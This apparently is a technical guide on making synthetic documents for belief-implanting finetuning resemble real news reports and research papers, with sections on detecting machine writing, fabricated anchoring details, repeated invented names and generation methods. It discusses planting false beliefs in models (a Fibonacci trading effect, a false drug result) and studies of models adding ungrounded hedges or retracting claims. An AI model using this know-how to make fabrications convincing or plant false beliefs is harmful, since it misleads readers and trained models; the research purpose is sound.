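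The newspaper audit depends on the accuracy of Pangram, and the audit team includes staff of the company that makes it. To test the detector, Russell and colleagues ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing articles with a language model. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles in the audit would be false alarms, though local news may be harder to judge than national opinion pieces. GPTZero flagged only 78% of a sample that Pangram had flagged as machine-written, so the true figure could be somewhat below 9.1%.

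This also affects anyone who collects real news to compare with synthetic documents or to show a model as examples. If the audit is right, about one in eleven recent articles is at least partly machine-written. Articles from before ChatGPT's release avoid the problem, but they may be out of date.

### Repairing a four-sentence report

Santa Clara University's *Teaching media sourcing literacy through annotations* describes a simple way to examine a report's evidence. Students make a spreadsheet with a row for each sourcing statement and columns for information about its source. The same method works on an invented report about Harrow Lane bridge:

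1. "Harrow Lane bridge has recently closed, sparking concern about the condition of local infrastructure."
2. "Experts say the closure underscores the importance of regular inspections."
3. "'Regular inspections are essential to keeping our communities safe,' said Dr Helen Marsh, a structural engineer."
4. "While some residents are frustrated by the disruption, others welcome the focus on safety, and the city must now balance both."

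| Sentence | Source | What an editor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Which city? When did it close, who closed it and why? Who is concerned? |
| 2 | "Experts" | Which experts, and have they seen the bridge? |
| 3 | Dr Helen Marsh | Who employs her? Where did she say this? What does it add to sentence 2? |
| 4 | "Some residents" and "others" | Who are they, and how did the reporter find them? Who thinks the city must balance both? |

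The grammar is faultless, but the report has no news after the first half of the first sentence. Its ending is also an unattributed opinion, which Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells reporters to avoid. A repaired version might read:

1. "LEEDS, 4 March — Leeds City Council closed Harrow Lane bridge at 6 a.m. on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two supports, council spokeswoman Priya Nair said."
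2. "Engineers had reported blocked drains beside both supports in 2019, according to a copy of their report that a member of the repair crew provided."
3. "'We told them the water had nowhere to go,' crew member Dave Holroyd, 58, said by phone."
4. "Nair declined to say whether the council had cleared the drains."

The lead now contains the newest fact, with a time, a place and a named source. The second sentence gives background and explains where the document came from. The quotation adds a complaint the council's spokeswoman would probably not volunteer, and the last sentence shows that the reporter asked about it. A sub-editor could cut the story after any sentence.

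Each repair in the second version needed a new fact, so better wording alone could not have produced it. All the facts are invented, and they make the second version both a better imitation and easier to disprove. A reader could ask the council whether it employs Priya Nair, or find out whether buses crossed the bridge that Tuesday. The first version has little to check beyond an undated closure and an engineer whose employer isn't named.

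### Easy to imitate, easy to refute

A news report is easier to imitate, sentence by sentence, than a forum thread. It usually has a single voice, whereas a thread needs a different one for each poster. Editors have already removed the slang and typing errors that models tend to leave out, stock phrases are normal, and the reader doesn't need to know a community's history. This comparison is based on the conventions of each genre, not on measurements, since the studies of news and threads used different readers and models. Even so, a classifier that used only grammatical features recognised machine-written news about 95% of the time in tests by Nieth and colleagues.

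The same conventions make a false report easier to refute, because a reporter's claims usually come with names, figures and dates that readers can check. A forum member's complaint about a slow bus, by contrast, may be impossible to disprove.

In the newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. One article claimed that 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure was 19%. Another, about its own newspaper's history, said the paper came out five times a week, when it came out twice.

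A fairly low error rate per claim can produce this result. If every article contained ten checkable claims (an invented figure) and errors were independent, an error rate of about 5% per claim would leave 41% of articles with at least one error. For the human articles, the rate per claim would be about 0.5%.

The language model may not account for the whole difference. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 but only 1.7% in larger ones, and smaller newspapers may have fewer people to check any article. Still, Pangram doesn't check facts when it labels an article, so the gap in accuracy is more informative than the differences in style.

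Quotations need a more careful check, because a machine-written article can contain real ones. The audit team ran Pangram separately on long quotations. Of the flagged articles with long quotations, 24% contained one that also looked machine-written, compared with 3% of the other articles. The reporter may still have copied such a quotation faithfully. In one article that Pangram judged human, a flagged quotation begins "This grant represents an important step forward", and the audit team thinks the reporter probably received it in that form. Press officers wrote bland statements long before language models did, so a quotation that restates the story's theme is weak evidence against the reporter.

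A lively quotation can also be false. One flagged article about a board of commissioners meeting quoted a named speaker as saying, "We're not trying to silence anyone." The sentence is short and conversational. But when the audit team checked the article against the meeting's transcript, most of the article's quotations did not appear in it, though many resembled something a speaker had said in different words.

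## Research papers

Few readers of a research paper can repeat the experiment, so they depend on the paper to show how far they should trust each claim. Many of the genre's conventions exist for that purpose. A language model can easily reproduce the abstract, the section headings and the cautious tone. The details that come from doing research are harder to reproduce, because nobody did the research a fabricated paper describes.

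### What the conventions tell a reader

A citation shows which claim the authors took from elsewhere and where readers can check it, so it belongs beside that claim. Three references after a sentence like "monitoring is important" support very little. Citation density, the number of citations for a given length of text, is therefore only a rough measure of how well a paper supports its claims.

Hedges are words such as *might* and *possible* that express uncertainty, while boosters such as *obviously* and *demonstrate* express certainty. Researchers discourage heavy use of either, according to *The (re-)instrumentalization of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)* (2020). *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) notes that the normal amount of hedging varies by section and language. A useful hedge marks the step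 in an argument where the evidence is weak.

The methods section should give enough detail for another team to repeat the work. Readers learn from the limitations where the result may not hold, and from reported failures, such as a broken instrument, what is missing from the data. Numbers are often untidy because participants drop out and instruments have errors.

### One results paragraph, twice

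Suppose engineers publish a paper about the cracks in Harrow Lane bridge. An over-clean results paragraph might read:

1. "Comprehensive monitoring revealed significant crack growth across the bridge's supports, with an average increase of 2%."
2. "These findings may suggest that environmental factors could potentially contribute to structural deterioration (Ahmed and Ruiz, 2019; Okafor, 2016)."
3. "The results underscore the crucial importance of regular monitoring, although further research is needed."

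A realistic version of the same results:

1. "We marked the cracks in supports 4 and 7 as Ahmed and Ruiz (2019) describe and measured them for 12 weeks after the closure."
2. "With no traffic on the bridge, the crack in support 4 grew from 212 to 219 mm, which may reflect corrosion caused by the blocked drain beside it (Okafor, 2016)."
3. "The crack in support 7 went from 148 to 149 mm, within our measurement error of 2 mm."
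4. "We have no readings for week 5, when a contractor painted over the marks, and we did not inspect the other nine supports."

| | Over-clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Two references after one general statement | One for the measuring method, one for the link between drains and corrosion |
| Hedge | Four (*may*, *suggest*, *could*, *potentially*), all on a claim few engineers would dispute | One (*may*), on the step from the growth to its cause |
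| Number | A rounded average with no error or sample size | Lengths before and after, the measurement error and the number of supports left out |

The average of 2% is correct, since the cracks grew by 3.3% and 0.7%, but it doesn't show that only one of them measurably grew. The phrase "across the bridge's supports" is an overclaim, because the team measured only two of the eleven supports. The over-clean version has four times as many hedges, but none in the sentence with that phrase.

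A model can invent exact-looking numbers such as 212 and 219 as easily as 2%, so they aren't evidence that anything was measured. But the numbers in a paper have to agree with one another. If a paper reported cracks in 30% of eleven supports, a reader could tell that something was wrong, because three supports would be 27% and four would be 36%.

### Summaries that claim too much

Real summaries show the same mismatch between the amount of hedging and its placement. In one clinical trial, patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis got more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the result as "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" after such operations. The model added a hedge (*suggests*) but left out the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period, which made the claim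 broader.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest from early 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("the drug helps teenagers"), stated a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

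The odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries, taken together, as in the original abstracts. They were about 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B, while the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Odds ratios like these are larger than the corresponding ratios of percentages. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of the 100 summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote from a simple prompt. That is a little over three times as many, but the odds rose from 20:80 to 65:35, which is 7.4 times as high.

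The models' summaries of the full articles were more likely to overgeneralize than those that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, with 4.85 times the odds (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of overgeneralizing to 1.9 times those with a simple request.

Some of these generalisations are mild, such as changing "was associated with" to "is associated with", where many readers would see little difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also judged generalisations against the original text, without assessing whether that text's conclusions were justified.

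### Doubts that the evidence doesn't raise

Some newer models make the opposite mistake. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs so that they would hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The researchers counted ungrounded qualifications, which are sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the material the model received. In a separate task, the models wrote paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, which is closer to generating a paper from scratch.

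| | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, revised results | The same, results written from the sheet | Authors' claims softened in revision | Authors' claims retracted in revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.04 | 0.15 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 0.52 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |

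Heavy qualification varies by model and request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the twelve models added ungrounded qualifications. GPT-6 Astra added the most when the prompt told it to address a reviewer's likely concerns. A request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention review still produced about 80% as many as the standard peer-review prompt. Asking for accuracy made claims narrower here but broader in the experiment with summaries. The tasks and models differ too much to show a trend, but neither result suggests that telling a model to be accurate is enough to match its claims to the evidence.

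An ungrounded doubt can still be right, because the model saw only one paragraph of the paper. Two PhD students therefore compared some of the revisions with the full papers. Of 60 ungrounded qualifications, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. GPT-6 Astra's retractions were warranted more often. Of the 18 changes that both students identified as retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. The model was fairly good at finding overclaims, but it also added caveats that a careful reader didn't need.

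Repeated self-criticism increases the effect. After one round of reviewing and revising their own paragraphs, three recent GPT models had retracted 11% to 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Using a critique-and-revise loop to make synthetic papers more realistic could produce the same result.

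A model's score is also a poor guide to whether the hedging is right. Liao and colleagues' two model reviewers preferred revisions that addressed a reviewer's concerns to merely polished ones, and their overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10 when another model deleted only the qualifications. Four PhD students found GPT-6 Astra's revisions that addressed the concerns harder to read. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), by contrast, adding hedges to confidently worded papers lowered the scores from all three model reviewers. The results may differ because Liao and colleagues showed their reviewers single paragraphs and asked whether the claims matched the evidence there.

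Published abstracts don't show a uniform change in hedging. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, compared trends before and after ChatGPT's release in 638,937 abstracts of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Measured in standard deviations of the monthly figures before the release, the yearly slope for hedging words fell by 1.31 in artificial intelligence, 0.98 in statistics and 0.56 in quantitative biology, but rose by 0.81 in medicine. These are changes in the trend, not in the amount of hedging, and Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute them to language models.

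Counts like these do not record where a word appears. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* that their list of hedges does not distinguish a *may* inside a quotation from one in a paper's own prose.

### What polishing removes

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared papers from before and after ChatGPT's release with passages they knew a model had edited. The papers came from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, and included 20,259 from 2020 to 2022 and 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. Because nobody knows how much of the later group a model edited, they also took one passage, usually from the introduction, from each of 3,000 papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve it. Their ten prompts, such as "Please polish the following text", were typical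 requests based on a survey of colleagues and students.

The table gives some of the word counts, per million words:

| | Papers, 2020–2022 | Papers, 2023–2024 | Original passages | GPT-3.5 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *utilize* | 222 | 454 | 257 | 1,906 |
| *enhance* | 127 | 403 | 198 | 1,306 |
| *significant* | 259 | 415 | 212 | 684 |
| *thus* | 451 | 364 | 488 | 99 |
| *usually* | 161 | 107 | 237 | 33 |

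Each word changed in frequency in the same direction in the real papers as in the edited passages, but by less. Miletić and Falk conclude that language models caused at least part of the change in style. Other words, such as *prompt*, became more common in the papers because the subject of the research changed.

Two of these words affect the strength of a claim. In the edited passages, the hedge *usually* became 86% less common, and *significant*, which has a technical meaning in statistics, became three times as common. So even polishing can change how strong a claim sounds, at least with an older model such as GPT-3.5.

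The team then reduced about 1,000 linguistic features to 24 and used them to distinguish between the two periods and between original and edited passages. The edited passages had longer words and more adverbial clauses, negations, commas and proper nouns. The originals had more conjunctions, compounds, brackets, dates and names of organisations. The features explained 29% of the variance between original and edited passages but were much weaker on the real papers. Given one paragraph from each period, the statistical model would rank the pair correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

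Miletić and Falk attribute the missing dates to missing references, because GPT-3.5 seldom wrote references and often deleted those in the original. The loss of brackets fits this explanation, since a citation such as "(Okafor, 2016)" contains both brackets and a date. But brackets and dates also occur elsewhere in a paper, so their loss is only indirect evidence about how often papers are cited, and a count of deleted citations would be more convincing. One feature, the frequency of common function words, rose in the later papers but fell in the edited passages, so this kind of editing can't explain every change in the literature.

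Twenty language researchers then compared 200 of the pairs, chosen from those with the largest differences. Each researcher judged 20 pairs, so every pair had two judges. The table shows how strongly they preferred the edited version, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 2 is the maximum. Cohen's *d* is the average preference divided by its standard deviation.

| | Average preference for the edited version | Cohen's *d* |
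|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.10 |

The edited passages therefore seemed clearer and no less trustworthy, even though GPT-3.5 often removed references. The experiment didn't test the effect of references separately, and a reader who wanted to check a claim might have judged differently. In interviews afterwards, five of the participants expressed mostly negative views of machine writing, although the overall ratings were favourable. They also said the number of references was one clue they had used to guess which text was machine-edited.

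### Excess vocabulary in whole literatures

The same kind of word count can estimate how many papers in a field had help from a language model. For example, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that the word *these* appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. If language models caused the whole excess, they helped with at least 17% of the abstracts.

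A simple equation gives a better estimate. Let *q* be the share of texts that contain the word, *u* the share expected without models, *m* the share among texts written with a model's help, and β the proportion of texts that had such help. Then

$$q=(1-\beta)\,u+\beta\,m$$

and, because *m* cannot exceed 1,

$$\beta=\frac{q-u}{m-u}\ \ge\ \frac{q-u}{1-u}$$

For *these*, the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for texts that contained at least one word from a larger group, drawn from 379 marker words. With a suitable group, nearly every text written with a model's help contains at least one of the words, so *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true figure. They applied the method to nearly 1.2 million papers:

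| Estimated share with a model's help | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

In passages of equal length from December 2025, the estimated share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Kobak and colleagues used frequency gaps to put the share for 2024 abstracts at 13.5% or more. Because that figure is a lower bound, it doesn't contradict the newer estimate of 31%.

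The new method assumes that human vocabulary would have continued along its old trend. But people may pick up words from machine text, or avoid words like *delve* once they become notorious. Kosch and colleagues studied 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, and found that marker words peaked around 2024 and then declined. Words in CHI papers had also begun to get longer before their authors could have used ChatGPT.

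Estimates for a whole literature are weak evidence about any one paper. If 68% of abstracts in December 2025 were written with a model's help, the equation implies that the word *these* appeared in about 58% of them and in 33% of the rest. Finding the word in an abstract would raise the probability that a model helped only from 68% to 79%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 57%. Larger groups of words are no better. At least one word from a group that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries already appeared in 83% of full papers in 2022.

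### Fabricated, or only polished?

The 89% estimate counts any biomedical paper that contains vocabulary typical of a language model, including real studies in which a model translated a few paragraphs, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten papers are fabricated. The estimates for 2025 range from 28% for papers from the UK to 85% for those from South Korea, probably largely because some researchers need more help with English than others.

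A fabricated paper and a real one polished by a model can share the same vocabulary and grammar, so a detector that recognises the model's style can't tell them apart. Polishing can also remove dates and references from a real paper, which makes it look more like a fabrication, and someone fabricating a paper can add dates and references to it. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) used a classifier to label which of 69,209 health informatics articles were written with a model's help. The labelled articles had about the same visibility and impact as the others, so machine style is not a good sign of poor research either.

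A recent biomedical paper with no trace of machine editing is probably unusual now, so a team that removes every trace from its synthetic papers may make them resemble papers from 2021 rather than current ones.

Content is more useful than style for identifying a fabrication. Polishing rarely changes a paper's claims. In tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra retracted only about 0.2% of claims when asked to polish. A real paper's figures should therefore still agree with one another after polishing, and any surviving citations should still support the sentences beside them. A fabricated paper may fail these checks, but so do some honest papers with mistakes, and a careful fabricator can make invented figures consistent. To find out whether anyone measured the crack in support 4, a reader would need the engineers' raw readings or an account from someone who was at the bridge.

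## Invented people, institutions, venues and dates

A single fact can show that an anchoring detail is false, whereas a forum post without typos is suspicious only because real members seldom write hundreds of them in a row. The repaired news report about Harrow Lane bridge opens "LEEDS, 4 March" and describes the council closing the bridge on Tuesday. In 2025, 4 March was a Tuesday, but in 2026 it was a Wednesday, so the report can't accurately describe a closure in 2026, however natural its prose.

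A reader can check such details by looking up a company or a conference, or by seeing whether two documents give the same date. A program could make the second check using only the corpus. An error isn't proof of fabrication, because people get names and dates wrong too.

### Six kinds of failure

All the examples in this table are invented, but the conference is real.

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
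|---|---|---|
| An institution that does not exist | "The Leeds Institute of Bridge Safety" | Look in company, charity and university registers |
| A real official in the wrong post | The national transport secretary appears as head of the council's bridge team | Look up who held the post on that date |
| A venue that did not meet that year | A paper "presented at ICCV 2024" | Look at the conference's past meetings: ICCV, on computer vision, takes place in odd-numbered years |
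| A date that conflicts with another document | The bridge closes on 4 March in one report, and a bus crosses it on 5 March in another | Put all the claims about one event in order |
| An event that no other source mentions | The bridge collapses, but there is no photograph, diversion notice or second report | Search for the sources that should mention it |
| A name that recurs across the corpus | Priya Nair is a council spokeswoman, a marine biologist and a pastry chef | Count names together with their roles |

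Some of these failures are stronger evidence of invention than others. Nobody can have presented a paper at ICCV 2024, because the conference is held only in odd-numbered years, but an event that no other source mentions may just be minor. Suppose that 90% of real bridge collapses leave some trace online and invented ones leave none. Finding no trace of a collapse then makes the odds of invention ten times higher. If only 1% of late buses leave a trace, finding none raises the odds by about 1%.

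Sutradhar and Roger set the disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot in December 2026, which was still in the future when they generated their documents, so no other source could have confirmed it. Similarly, a language model without a search tool cannot confirm an event later than its training data, because it would have no record of it even if it were real.

Some fabricated documents fail several checks at once. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) searched Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for papers from the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Of the 1,661 records they found, six were papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 named journals with no exact match in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. These records gave publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of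 them entered DataCite, a separate registry, in March or April 2026. Both journals have websites that list real ISSNs (serial numbers that identify periodicals) as their own, one of which belongs to a Chinese journal called *Functional Materials*.

Researchers often upload papers years after publishing them, so the gap between the dates does not prove deliberate backdating on its own, though Brzozowski and Chung call it proof. It becomes convincing when combined with the missing journals and the pace of the uploads, about 25 a day for two months.

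### The "Fibonacci Trading" context

Slocum and colleagues print a complete universe context full of anchoring details. In it, traders unconsciously place orders at prices that reflect the Fibonacci sequence. A Dr. Elena Marconi discovers this in 2018, and the "Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute" confirms it with data on 14 million trades. Dr. James Chen of Stanford then finds the mechanism with brain scans, and a Swiss hedge fund, Aurelius Capital, uses it to improve its predictions by 23%.

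The team labels the context false, so nobody made the discovery. Some of the details around it are real, however:

| Detail | Does it exist? | How a reader would know |
|---|---|---|
| Price levels of 23.6%, 38.2% and 61.8% | Yes | Dividing 1 by 1.618, the golden ratio, gives 0.618. Its square is 0.382 and its cube 0.236. Many traders deliberately mark these levels on charts. |
| Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute | Apparently not | Oxford has a Mathematical Institute and an Oxford-Man Institute of Quantitative Finance, and the name resembles a blend of the two. The university's list of departments would settle it. |
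| Aurelius Capital, a Swiss hedge fund | The name does, but the description is doubtful | Aurelius Capital Management, known for suing Argentina over unpaid bonds, is a New York firm. The Swiss commercial register would show whether another firm uses the name. |
| Dr. James Chen, Stanford neuroscientist | Stanford does, but his name is too common to settle the question | Search for the brain-scan study instead of the man. |
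| Dr. Elena Marconi | Not as the discoverer | The context gives her no employer, journal or paper title, and a "groundbreaking" paper from 2018 should have left citations. |

Someone who checked only the percentages would find many genuine pages about them and might then trust the rest. A specialist could become suspicious without looking anything up, because the institute analyses trades but reports a pattern in limit orders. These are instructions to buy or sell at a set price, and many never result in a trade. The mismatch may just be loose wording, but a real paper would have to specify which data it used.

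Details that the context leaves out can vary between documents, so Marconi may work in Milan in one and Zurich in another. When Slocum and colleagues had a model make documents more consistent with their context, the trained model believed the false fact more strongly. But this revision can't fix details missing from the context.

### One name, 439,000 times

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that uses SDF in its experiments, counted 439,000 occurrences of "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data. This figure can't be converted to a rate per document without the total number of documents. A standard training run at Apollo uses about 9,600 documents of about 2,100 tokens each. If all the occurrences came from one such run, there would be about 46 per document, so they presumably come from many runs.

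Apollo recommends starting with about five documents, reading them for mistakes, and revising the universe context and prompts before generating more. This works well for finding implausible institutions but often misses repeated names. Suppose 30% of documents contained the name "Sarah Chen". It would appear in two or more of the five documents only 47% of the time.

The most common invented names differ between models. Brzozowski and Chung gave models from three companies 30 prompts that each asked for a fictional expert or researcher. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) used "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93%, and the highest rate for "Elara Voss", the most common name from OpenAI's models, was 23%. These rates are rough because there were only 30 prompts, and the true figure for Claude Sonnet 4 could plausibly be between about 50% and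 80%.

The names also changed between versions. "Elena Vasquez" fell to about 6% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a characteristic name can hint at when someone generated a text. It was also the most common author name in the 1,655 Zenodo records, appearing on 77 papers, even though Brzozowski and Chung had searched only by journal. This is much better evidence of machine authorship than a single paper would be, since real people have that name.

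Brzozowski and Chung also argue that models pair names far more often than chance would predict. In answers to prompts for two experts, Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" 60% of the time and "Marcus Chen" 30% of the time. Both names appeared in 23% of answers, only a little above the 18% expected if they were chosen independently (0.60 × 0.30). The evidence is stronger for Claude Opus 4, which used both names in 20% of answers, compared with an expected 10%. The pair also exceeded chance in most of the other versions. The names do seem to be linked, but with so few answers, the strength of the link is uncertain.

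Apollo wrote most of its documents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never used "Sarah Chen" in its 30 answers about a single expert. With so few answers, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. An earlier model may also have written the affected documents, or the name may be more common in news reports and memos than in answers about a fictional expert. A developer should therefore count names in the kinds of documents the corpus will contain.

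Researchers have larger samples for fiction. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models write 20,000 stories from prompts such as "Write a story." The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of them, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. Settings were also repetitive, with a lighthouse in 51% of the stories. The prompts gave no details, and a more specific request, such as one for a report about a named bridge, would probably produce less repetition. However, Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

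*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* measures repetition as the probability that two characters, picked at random from a collection, have the same name. If there are *N* characters and name *i* belongs to *c<sub>i</sub>* of them, the probability is

$$\mathrm{SR}=\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If 20 of 100 characters are called Elias and all the others have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is (20 × 19)/(100 × 99), or 3.8%. In stories by 19 models given no special instructions about names, the average was 7.3%.

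Repeated names can also leave a trace in a model trained on the documents. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a way to recover training text by comparing the model's token probabilities after further training, *p*<sub>ft</sub>, with those before, *p*<sub>base</sub>. At each step, the method picks the next token from an adjusted distribution

$$p_{\text{CDD}}\propto\frac{p_{\text{ft}}^{\,1+\beta}}{p_{\text{base}}^{\,\beta}}$$

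where a larger β exaggerates whatever the training changed. Suppose that after "Dr." the training raised the probability of "Elena" from 1% to 10% and left "Susan" at 5%. The trained model prefers "Elena" by two to one. With β at 1, the preference becomes twenty to one (0.10²/0.01 compared with 0.05²/0.05). According to Brzozowski and Chung, the method turned up a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in models trained on five unrelated subjects, all with documents by Claude Sonnet. Someone could therefore discover a corpus's favourite name without seeing any of its documents.

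### Banning names or supplying them

Apollo tried adding an "anti-universe", a section that lists things to leave out, such as overused names and phrases, to the prompt. It also tried putting randomly generated names into each prompt. Apollo reports success with the random names but gives no figures for either remedy.

The fiction study tested ban lists, but not random names. It gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told the model not to use them. It also tested a reviewer that looked up names in a database and requested changes if any were too common. In the third method, a running count, the model wrote a story with placeholders and proposed five sets of names, with a probability for each. A program then chose the most probable set in which every name had a frequency below 2%, both in the model's earlier stories and in those written so far.

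| | Chance that two characters share a name | First names found in US records (English stories) | First names found in Berlin birth records (German stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 7.3% | 52% | 43% |
| List of 20 banned names | 1.6% | 20% | 9% |
| Reviewer with a database | 1.0% | 38% | 21% |
| Running count | 0.4% | 44% | 42% |

The study concludes that ban lists only move the repetition to new names, but in its own figures the lists cut the chance of a shared name by more than three quarters. The replacement names are a more serious problem for synthetic documents. Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times, and the share of first names found in official records fell by more than half in English and by about four fifths in German. An unusual name may suit a fantasy story, but a council spokeswoman called Hemlock would make a news report less believable.

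A general request to avoid clichéd names didn't help. The running count worked best but used 3.3 times as many tokens. It also needs a shared record of all the names so far, which makes it harder to generate thousands of documents in parallel.

Random names avoid that problem. If a program draws them from a census in proportion to how common they are, their frequencies will be right, though a name may still be wrong for a person's age or country. And if every document gets a new set, the discoverer of the Fibonacci effect will have different names in different documents.

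Some repetition is also realistic. A council's spokeswoman appears in many reports about that council, just as Marconi should appear in most documents about her discovery. It makes sense to put the main people in the universe context, with their employers and dates, and to use random names for passers-by and other minor figures. A check for repetition should count roles as well as names, so that it flags Priya Nair if she appears in fifty professions but not if she appears in fifty council stories.

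### Real names, invented names or none

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the people and institutions in synthetic documents affect what a model believes. They suspected that a model might learn more from sources that look reliable. They took a finished corpus and had Claude make minimal changes to produce four alternative versions:

- one with well-known, credible people and institutions in place of the fictional ones
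- one with believable fictional people and institutions
- one with no affiliations or other signs of credibility
- one with everyday language in place of technical terms

They then trained models on each version. Whether the documents used real names, invented names or no names made no difference to how strongly the models believed the false facts. Everyday language weakened belief on some tests, especially one in which the model reads a true and a false universe context and chooses the more likely one. The reason is unclear, because removing the technical terms often also made the documents more generic.

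The experiment measured belief, and the team doesn't report whether a reader or a classifier could tell the versions apart. The belief scores would be the same whether the models represented the invented institutions as fictional and learned the claims anyway, or didn't distinguish them from real ones at all. Claude also left most of each document unchanged, so any stylistic signs of machine writing were probably still present in every version.

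A person with a search engine can find out in minutes that an institute doesn't exist, but the model couldn't look institutions up during training. The result therefore doesn't mean that invented institutions are hard to detect. It also comes from corpora in which thousands of documents agree. Credible names might matter more if there were only a few documents, or if other documents contradicted them.

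### The cost of real names

Replacing invented people with real ones attributes false statements to people who never made them, though it may make documents look more genuine. Slocum and colleagues give an example from a related experiment with synthetic conversations. An assistant supports the false 450°F rule for cakes by recommending *Professional Baking*, a textbook by the real author Wayne Gisslen, and a manual from the Culinary Institute of America, which is also real.

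A false baking temperature does an author little harm, but other false facts are more serious. For example, the team used the false claim that Relyvrio, a real drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results. If a document attributed this claim to a real neurologist, patients might take it as her advice and follow it.

The names can also spread beyond the documents. When the team asked a model trained on the Fibonacci documents to improve a trading algorithm, it based its plan on "Dr. Elena Marconi's 2018 research". If the documents had named a real economist, the model could have credited her with a finding she never made, and the user would have had no reason to doubt it. If the developers published their corpus, others might train models on it too.

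Real names don't necessarily make a document harder to expose, either. A reader can search an economist's publications, and the economist can say that she never did the study. Replacing an invented person with a real one in the wrong role is another failure on the list. In the experiment, real names did not strengthen belief, so a team that only wants to implant a belief has little reason to use them. It could leave out names, although an unattributed claim is less natural in a news report than in a forum thread.

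Invented names reduce the harm but don't remove it. There are certainly real people called Priya Nair, and a random name generator will produce many others that belong to someone. The risk is greater if the job and city also match, so a program that supplies names should check the whole combination. An invented person can also have a real employer. The spokeswoman in the report about Harrow Lane bridge is invented, but Leeds City Council is real, and the report implies that the council may have ignored a warning about blocked drains. Inventing a city would protect the council, but a reader could check a map and find that the city doesn't exist.

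## Making synthetic documents closer to their genre

A program can give every minor figure in a corpus a plausible name, but it can't add the digressions, uneven lengths and awkward sourcing of real documents. Developers have five main ways to reproduce these features more closely. They can show the generating model real documents, fine-tune it on them, have a base model write the draft, keep the most human-like of several drafts, or have a model criticise and rewrite each draft.

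### Real documents in the prompt

Exemplar conditioning requires a pool of real documents from the genre. For each synthetic document, a program adds a few of these to the prompt, with an instruction to match their style but not their content. A model asked to report the closure of Harrow Lane bridge might receive three local news stories about a burst water main, a school fire and a planning dispute. The stories show how short the quotations are, where the time of day appears and how abruptly a report can end, which the words "news report" don't convey.

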